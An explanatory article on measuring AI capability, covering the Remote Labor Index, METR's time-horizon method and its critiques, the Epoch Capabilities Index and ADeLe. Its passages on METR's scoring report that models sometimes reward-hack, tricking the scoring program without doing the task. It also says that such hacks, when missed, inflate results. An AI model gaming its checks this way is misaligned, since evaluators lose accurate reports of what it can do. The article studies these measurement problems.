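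A failure is mainly due to the setup if the agent ran out of time, lacked a necessary program or couldn't open a file. It is harder to explain GPT-5.5's failure on the bathroom project this way, because the agent had up to a day to use Blender, a capable 3D program, and still submitted a malformed 3D model along with a generated picture. The clearest test of whether the setup is limiting the score is to improve it while keeping the AI model the same. If the score jumps, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI preserved its memory, the earlier score understated the model's ability.

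An employer deciding whether to use an agent may not need to separate the model from its software, because the two come together. The distinction matters more for forecasts, because a company can install missing software in an afternoon, but a model that can't tell whether a ring looks professional needs better training.

### What a perfect score would leave out

Mazeika and colleagues note that an AI could complete every RLI project and still be worse than people at remote work that the index doesn't cover. One large omission is conversation with clients. The agents' instructions include "Do not ask any questions". A freelancer could ask the earbud company which feature matters most, send a rough animation and revise it after hearing the client's reaction. Tutoring and customer service consist mostly of such exchanges, so RLI excludes them.

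RLI also omits teamwork and continuing responsibility. It includes no project management and no long-term contract work, such as looking after a client's accounts or website for a year. Evaluators grade each project when the agent hands it in, so the agent never has to fix a fault the client finds a month later or remember what the client wanted on an earlier project.

Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI systems that score high on all three benchmarks to change workers' jobs more than replace them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

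The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work by design, even when a digital project depends on it. The bathroom project, for example, comes with photographs and measurements of the room. Somebody had to visit the apartment to take these before an agent could start.

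## METR's time horizon: measuring ability by the length of tasks

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that evaluators expect it to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Most people know what two hours of work is, whereas scores on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index mean little to someone who hasn't seen the tasks. The chart of time horizons became famous, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

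### How METR measures it

The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact, to training a classifier, to much longer projects. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first times skilled people doing the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these people have about five years' relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and work as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. For 29% of the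 tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then gives the model a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. METR uses software and human reviewers to check for *reward hacks*, which are runs where the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and corrects the scores of those runs.

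Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *t* is the number of minutes a human takes to do a task, and *p* is the model's probability of success. The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The constant *α* is the logarithm of the odds on a one-minute task, and *β* is how much that logarithm falls each time the task length doubles. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes.

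Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, lengthening a task from 5 minutes to 10 has the same effect on the odds of success as lengthening it from 5 hours to 10.

### A worked example with GPT-5

In August 2025, METR first measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points determine the whole curve of success rate against task length.

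Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes log₂(137/25) = 2.454 doublings. Over that range the logarithm of the odds falls from ln 4 = 1.386 to zero, so

*β* = 1.386 / 2.454 ≈ 0.565

Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. An eight-hour task lasts 480 minutes, which is 1.81 doublings longer than 137. The logarithm of the odds is −0.565 × 1.81 ≈ −1.02, and the predicted success rate is

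*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^1.02) ≈ 26%

The same calculation gives predictions for other lengths:

| Human time | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 137 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. On this curve, GPT-5 would fail about one in sixteen five-minute tasks but complete a few week-long ones. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about half a minute or less. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

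The 80% horizon is also less reliable than the 50% one, because a curve with only two constants can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that getting better at long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, so it drops below 80% at a shorter task length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent statistical critique, concludes that the 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

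The predicted success rate of 26% is an average over eight-hour tasks, and GPT-5's chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. In their analysis, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Trying again after a failure therefore often won't help.

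The curve also doesn't explain why models fail at long tasks. METR's 2025 post announcing the measure suggested that agents fail more often because they can't string many steps together than because they lack the skills for single steps. That is plausible, but long tasks may also contain harder steps. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data can't separate these explanations. When the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a constant risk of failure per minute on each task, provided the risk differs between tasks. GPT-5 meets this condition, since its 80% horizon is 25 minutes, or 18% of its 50% horizon of 137 minutes. Its curve is also compatible with a risk that rises as the work goes on, or one that falls slightly.

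### The trend up to January 2026

To measure progress, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it grows by a factor of 3.3 each year.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version, expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the old versions were confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

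The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. But the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Although the models themselves had not changed, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 214 minutes.

METR had no rigid rule for choosing the new tasks, so it thinks their range of difficulty is probably slightly different from that of the earlier ones. As with most benchmarks, the tasks aren't a random sample. GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes therefore applies to this suite, and another reasonable suite could give a noticeably different number.

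The scaffold mattered less. METR also moved its tests to new software in January. On the old tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes with the old software to 78 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Most such differences were within the noise, although o3 and GPT-4o solved significantly more tasks with the old software.

### When the long tasks ran out

In February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart, with a far wider margin of error than earlier models had. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The other figures below come from January's *Time Horizon 1.1*.

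| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but it had few that Opus 4.6 failed. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The data therefore showed that the model's time horizon was long but put only a loose upper limit on it.

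With so few long tasks, a single one can move the estimate by hours. Suppose Opus 4.6's success curve is as steep as GPT-5's, falling by about 14 percentage points per doubling of task length near the 50% mark. One more success among the 19 long tasks would raise the success rate on them by 5.3 points. If only those tasks determined the horizon, it would grow by 5.3/14 of a doubling, or about 30%, from 12 hours to 15.5. The same 30% would add less than four minutes to a 12-minute horizon. The real shift depends on the task and on how tightly the shorter tasks constrain the curve.

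The lengths of the long tasks were also uncertain, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had to estimate the rest.

Saturation also made the results more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In March METR corrected a mistake in its *regularization*, a statistical penalty that stops a curve from following the data too closely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that the chart might soon be obsolete.

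In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. For a model at that level, METR could still rule out a short horizon, but it couldn't reliably distinguish 20 hours from 60.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version on 20 November, with an expanded suite (TH2) that adds much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) combined this version with other evidence on whether public models can speed up AI research.

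*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year, three times the yearly growth the 2025 paper found.

Earlier measurements fit this pace. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3.6 hours on the January suite, and GPT-6 Astra came out about 13 months later. Going from 3.6 hours to a 40-hour week takes about 3.5 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. The two figures come from different suites, so the close agreement is partly luck.

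Forecasts based on the older, slower trend were too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought 24 hours was much too conservative. METR's November result is close to January's 80th percentile.

Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as they were for the long tasks in the old one, because four attempts at a 40-hour task take a month of one professional's working time. But even a large error would make little difference. If the estimates for the longest tasks were double the true times, a 40-hour horizon would really be 20 hours, and at the current pace models make up that difference in less than four months.

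### Tasks that need judgment

METR's time-horizon tasks must be *verifiable tasks*, meaning that a program can score the answers. Developers can also use such programs to train models, as with ARC's grid puzzles, so models are best trained to do the tasks that are easiest to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the main open question is how far progress on verifiable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

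For the November update, METR added tasks of that second kind from its own field. In one, a model designs a new test of AI abilities and METR's researchers judge whether they could use it. A good test has to measure something that matters and be hard to cheat on, and a researcher may not discover a design's flaws until after running it. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful.

The designs did improve, though. A year earlier, METR had rated models' work on this task "clearly below the bar", but it rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Evidently, reaching the bar was not enough to make a design useful to METR.

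Models did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments. No program can check whether an argument is good, so such tests have to rely on human ratings. In September, METR (2026) had also used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments as one of five tasks for testing Opus 5.5 before its release. Another of the five was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition in AI research and development whose results are much easier to check.

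These results are weaker evidence than the time horizons, because there are few judgment tasks and the ratings have no natural unit. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year can't be converted into a doubling time, and nobody can say when the next step will come. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

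A researcher's job includes choosing which question to study and noticing bad arguments, as well as writing code. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about a week is little evidence of how well it does the first two, so it is an incomplete measure of general competence even for work done entirely on a computer.

### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person, so a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work unsupervised for 40 hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up. A long task in METR's sense is something like repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new fault. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many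 people or copies of a model could split them up, so a model that spent a long time working through them wouldn't show a long horizon.

A time horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do all tasks of that length. Even within METR's suite, a model fails half of the tasks at its 50% horizon, and the suite contains little beyond programming and related work and no physical tasks.

An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do a normal day's work, although Transformer notes that people who share the chart often imply that models may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR compares the people it times to new employees or freelancers, who know nothing about the project beyond the instructions. If a newcomer needs eight hours to fix a fault that the engineer who wrote the program could fix in two, a model with an eight-hour horizon would have even odds of saving that engineer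 two hours. METR's tasks also leave out dealing with other people, which is much of a job.

### Other digital work and messy tasks

Horizons differ widely even between kinds of digital work. In 2025 METR's Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied the method to other benchmarks. The best models had horizons of about an hour or more on many tests of coding and reasoning, but only about two minutes on *visual computer use*, in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Kwa and Cheng suspected that poor tools were part of the reason. These figures are old, and the horizons have surely grown since. Horizons in the other fields also grew exponentially, but METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

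A 2025 model that could complete an hour-long programming task might still fail to change a setting in an unfamiliar menu, which takes a person a couple of minutes. An average horizon for all digital work would therefore depend heavily on how much weight each kind of task received.

In some fields the measure barely works. Kwa and Cheng found only a weak link between human time and AI success on questions about videos. A person may need two hours to watch a film and answer one question about it, but the question may be easy for a model. Mertens and colleagues later found a similarly weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When success hardly depends on task length, the fitted curve is almost flat, and a small improvement can move the point where it crosses 50% from minutes to days.

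METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues rated them on 16 features that make a task "messy", such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged the whole result instead of relying on a scoring program. Code that passes every automatic test can still lack documentation or be too tangled for others to maintain.

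Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times the 80% time horizon measured inside OpenAI and 41 times the one measured inside Google.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few people or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis that the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) published on 29 November, accounts for this uncertainty in its results.

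The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a stated horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

The trend holds up better because misjudging every task's length by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between models' horizons. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR believes, a model with a measured horizon of one hour has a true horizon of two hours, and a later model measured at four hours has a true horizon of eight, so the later model is still two doublings ahead.

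METR ignores failed human attempts, which makes its time horizons too short. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six, but that attempt is left out of the average. Including failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR also points out an error in the opposite direction, since a professional who already knows the project would finish faster than the people it timed. The right correction depends on whether the comparison is with a newcomer or an experienced employee.

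Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the measured times for long tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need, and the time horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check.

### Wrongly credited successes

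If METR's reviewers miss a reward hack, it counts as a success. One false success among hundreds of short tasks barely changes the estimated horizon, but one on a long task can lengthen it by hours, as with Opus 4.6. Long tasks are probably also harder to review, since there is more work to check for shortcuts.

METR has responded by removing or repairing tasks that are easy to cheat on and having several people check each suspicious run before publishing. This is more careful than the scoring of most benchmarks, but it depends on software or a reviewer flagging the run, and nobody knows how many hacks go unnoticed.

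A measured time horizon can also be too short because a faulty scoring program rejects correct answers or because the model reaches its token limit before finishing a task. METR checks for both problems, but there are so few long tasks that even one remaining fault could noticeably change the estimate.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a *spline*, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and fitted it to the data from METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. All the models shared one spline, so it shows how human time relates to difficulty for AI in general.

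The result was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes, so a small improvement can raise a model's time horizon from about 2 minutes to 30. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

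To check that the spline wasn't just fitting noise, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each method on four, and predicted successes in the fifth. The spline predicted better on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of those the new estimate fell outside METR's original 95% interval. The weakness therefore mainly affects the older models on the chart, not current ones.

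METR had already written in January that some kind of spline would be better. It had kept the simple curve partly to keep the method easy to understand. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one for each model, which is probably why they did not improve on the simple curve.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on the suite without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track software ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

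The finding means that time horizons could be misleading for the longest tasks, because difficulty need not keep rising steadily from a day's work to a month's. If difficulty levels off somewhere in that range, a modest improvement in a model could raise its horizon sharply, but if difficulty starts rising faster, even a real improvement would barely raise it. METR's usual curve would not show either change in difficulty.

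### Whether the trend must continue

Several kinds of trend fit the measurements up to early 2026. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reanalysed the original 2025 paper's data and found that they were also compatible with a coming plateau. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable models to the January 2026 data. All four fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

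In response to the suggestion that time horizons might plateau, METR said it had seen no sign of their growth slowing. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where the curve will level off. That is a good reason not to publish a predicted ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

Measurements since then count against an early plateau in software horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour when the 2025 paper appeared, and the best models reached about a working week in November 2026.

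## The Epoch Capabilities Index: combining many tests into one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, which researchers call a *capability index*. METR's time horizon, by contrast, comes from a single suite of mostly software tasks. Epoch AI publishes the ECI mainly because benchmarks saturate, meaning that newer models score close to the maximum. GPT-4 would score near zero on any test hard enough to challenge a model from late 2026, so no single benchmark can show how far apart the two are.

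### How the index puts models and tests on one scale

The method adapts *item response theory*, which psychologists use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predict a model's score on a test as

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*x*)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *α* is the test's slope. The function σ is the same S-shaped (logistic) curve that METR uses, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model one unit above the test's difficulty should score 73% if the slope is 1, and 88% if it is 2.

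METR bases each task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it. The ECI uses no information about people, and a test counts as difficult if models do badly on it.

Suppose an older model has taken only an easy test and a newer model only a hard one, and both scored 73%. Both tests have a slope of 1. A third model, the bridge, has taken both.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge model | 88% | 50% |
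| Older model | 73% | not taken |
| Newer model | not taken | 73% |

Solving the formula for *C* − *D* gives *C* − *D* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score. The bridge model is 2 units above the easy test and level with the hard one, so the hard test is 2 units more difficult. If the easy test's difficulty is 0, the older model's capability is 1 and the newer model's is 3. The formula also predicts the missing scores, which are 27% for the older model on the hard test and 95% for the newer model on the easy one.

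In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, so one bridge is not enough. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A program then adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones.

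Unlike most item response models, this one uses an AI model's average score on a whole benchmark, because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would make it count twice, even though the questions were the same.

The formula depends only on differences, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave its predictions unchanged. Researchers have to choose a zero and a unit for the scale. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 in the paper, while the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

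### Scores in late 2026

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee compares the leading models from early autumn, with separate scores for mathematics and software.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | below 170 | 167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | below 170 | – |

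Astra's overall lead of 2 points is small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released almost 14 months apart, differ by 20 points, so at that pace 2 points is about six weeks of progress. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places, though Hong found that neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

A software company choosing a model by the overall index would pick Astra, but Fable 5.1 is ahead by 3 points on software tests. Ho and colleagues found similar patterns in older models. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

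When Epoch AI built a mathematics index for an earlier report, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as it does on the main index. If the scores above work the same way, Astra's 170 in mathematics and 164 in software mean that it has gone further beyond those two models in mathematics than in software. It could still be worse at mathematics than at software, because neither scale measures how good those two models were in each subject.

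### An index that simply averages

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines test results more simply, as a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists the nine tests in version 4.1.1, including tests of office work, business software, coding in a terminal, physics problems and factual knowledge. An average is easier to understand than a fitted capability, and anyone who dislikes the weights can change them. But it works only for models with results on every test, and replacing a test changes every model's score.

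GPT-6 Astra's scores show how much the mix of tests can matter. On 3 September 2026, Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, five points behind Fable 5.1. By 9 September it scored 53, level with Fable 5.1. The most likely reason is a change in the tests, since Artificial Analysis revised the index that month. Someone comparing Astra's two scores without knowing about the revision would think it had got worse.

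Gains on some tests can also cancel out losses on others in an average. Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a large improvement for anyone who relies on its facts. On a test of long office projects, graders preferred Astra's analysis but thought its work was less well presented.

The ECI works better with new tests because it estimates each test's difficulty instead of treating 50% on an easy test and 50% on a hard test as equal. It is weakest on the newest tests. Few models have done well on them yet, so the data come from the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the index probably overstates how hard these tests are.

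### Whether there is one general ability to measure

The index is most useful if scores on different tests reflect one broad ability. There is good evidence that they rise together. A model's capability number explained, on average, 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These percentages are somewhat inflated because that number was calculated partly from the same scores.

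Ho and colleagues also tested how well the index predicts METR's time horizon, which is not part of the index. They estimated the relationship using about 60% of the models in METR's 2025 data, then checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. This is a fairer test, but time horizons and index scores both rise with every generation of models, so a prediction from release dates alone might also have done well.

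Most of the evidence for a general factor has that problem, which Krakauer illustrated with children's height and vocabulary. A convincing study would compare many models released at about the same time, on tests that differ from one another more than question papers do.

The ADeLe Team, a research group with a rival method, points out that studies of this kind have found different numbers of abilities in models. In 2023 Burnell and others found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found one. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found two. The larger corresponded roughly to the ECI, and Burnham called the other "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models.

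The ADeLe Team blames changing models and narrow collections of tests. Factor analysis, the usual statistical method, identifies abilities that explain why some models score higher than others. It can't detect an ability that every model has or every model lacks, because that ability explains no differences in scores. This seriously limits its use for inferring general competence. For example, if none of the models can pick up a cup, data about how they differ won't reveal that this ability is missing.

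The tests in the index make the problem worse. Ho and colleagues write that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and is far from covering all economically useful tasks. Nearly all the tests are digital tasks with answers that are easy to grade. A strong common factor across them could reflect general ability or skill at the kinds of tasks developers can most easily train models to do.

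Dhar and colleagues go further and reject the assumption of a hidden trait. In their thought experiment, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One assumes that all three sports depend on an "athletic intelligence" and designs for that, but the sports make incompatible demands and no such trait exists. Another tries only to raise the robot's average result across the three sports, and succeeds.

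The story shows that a system can be broadly capable without having one underlying ability. It doesn't show that AI models lack one, since Dhar and colleagues chose sports that conflict. An average over the tests a model has taken doesn't require a single underlying ability, but the ECI does when it is used to predict a model's score on tests it hasn't taken or to compare two models through a bridge. If the older model in the example had taken only a coding test and the newer one only a history test, the 2-unit gap between them would mean little unless coding and history ability rise together.

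### What a point on the scale means

The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 166 is not 11% more capable than one that scores 150, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming, but it is unclear whether each ECI point represents the same amount of improvement.

The S-shaped curve determines how much capability a given rise in score represents. On a test with a slope of 1, rising from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, and so does rising from 73% to 88%. Another curve could fit the scores about as well but make the second rise count for more or less than the first. Ho and colleagues tried relaxing the shape, but any version of the index has to assume some relationship between scores and capability, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine which is right.

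The same progress can therefore look steady or explosive, depending on the scale. In the 2025 data, leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on the index, at a roughly constant rate. Each unit corresponded to a 40-fold increase in METR's time horizon, so time horizons grew nearly eightfold a year. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither measures how much more useful the models became.

Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in terms of familiar jumps between models instead, such as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That works for people who have used both models, although they may disagree about how big the jump was. It is much less helpful for forecasting, because someone who hears that a future model will be two such jumps beyond today's best still doesn't know what it will be able to do.

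### ADeLe: rating what each task demands

ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, rates how much of each ability a task requires. Researchers choose the abilities in advance. The first version has 18 scales, including reasoning, attention, metacognition, comprehension and knowledge of different sciences. Experts wrote a rubric for each scale that describes what its levels mean.

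A hypothetical question about how many millilitres of a drug to give a child might require level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 4 in medical science. Suppose one model can usually handle quantitative reasoning up to level 5 but medical science only up to level 3, and another can usually handle reasoning up to level 3 and medical science up to level 5. The two could have the same ECI, but ADeLe would predict that only the second would answer correctly.

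To build these profiles, the team ran 15 models on tasks whose demands had been rated and recorded how often each model succeeded at each level of demand. The models came from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMA family and a set of Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The team then used a further statistical step to predict success on individual questions.

The team measured accuracy with a statistic called AUROC. It is the probability that the method had predicted a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen question the model got right than for a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, and so would assigning every question the model's average success rate, because that would never rank one question above another.

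| | Lowest of 15 models | Mean | Highest of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The small drop between the two rows is the most impressive part, because a claim of general competence also covers unfamiliar tasks. However, an AUROC of 0.80 means that the method ranks one pair in five incorrectly, and the unfamiliar tasks were still tests for language models rather than jobs.

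The team reports that using many scales predicts success substantially better than using any single one. We would expect this if models have uneven abilities, and it is a direct reason not to rely on one number. ADeLe's scales also stay the same when a new model comes out, because each level is defined by a written description. ECI values are estimated from the models and benchmarks in the collection, so adding results can change the scores of old models.

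Rating demands can also expose tests that don't measure what their builders say. For 14 benchmarks, the team compared the abilities that the builders claimed to test with those that the questions required. The overlap was highest, at 40%, for a science test called SciBench, and it was zero for nine of the 14, including the SAT and a set of law school admission questions. Some of these figures may be too low, since a builder who writes "reasoning" may not have listed every skill that reasoning problems require. But they agree with the weak validity evidence that Bean and colleagues found in their review of benchmarks.

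Someone still has to choose the 18 scales. The ADeLe Team thinks the starting list matters little, as long as researchers check how well it predicts success and drop the scales that don't help. But that check can't reveal a missing ability if none of the tasks requires it. Version 1.0 has no scale for physical skill, though the team says it could extend the method to robots. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, so the accuracy figures may not hold for the agents of late 2026.

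### Reading the pace of progress from an index

In November 2026, METR used a capability index to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its staff had worked with the company from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

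Comparing rates of improvement on the ECI requires each point to represent the same amount of improvement. Suppose scores rose by 15 points in one year and 28.5 in the next, which is 1.9 times as many. If each point in the upper range represented only about half as much real improvement as a point lower down, there would have been no acceleration. The formula assumes that points are equal, and researchers have no independent measure of ability to test this assumption, so they can only check whether other measures agree. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration since 2023 in the ECI and in METR's time horizons, but both rely heavily on programming, so they could share the same distortion.

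The result also depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure dropped from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure could be misleading. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

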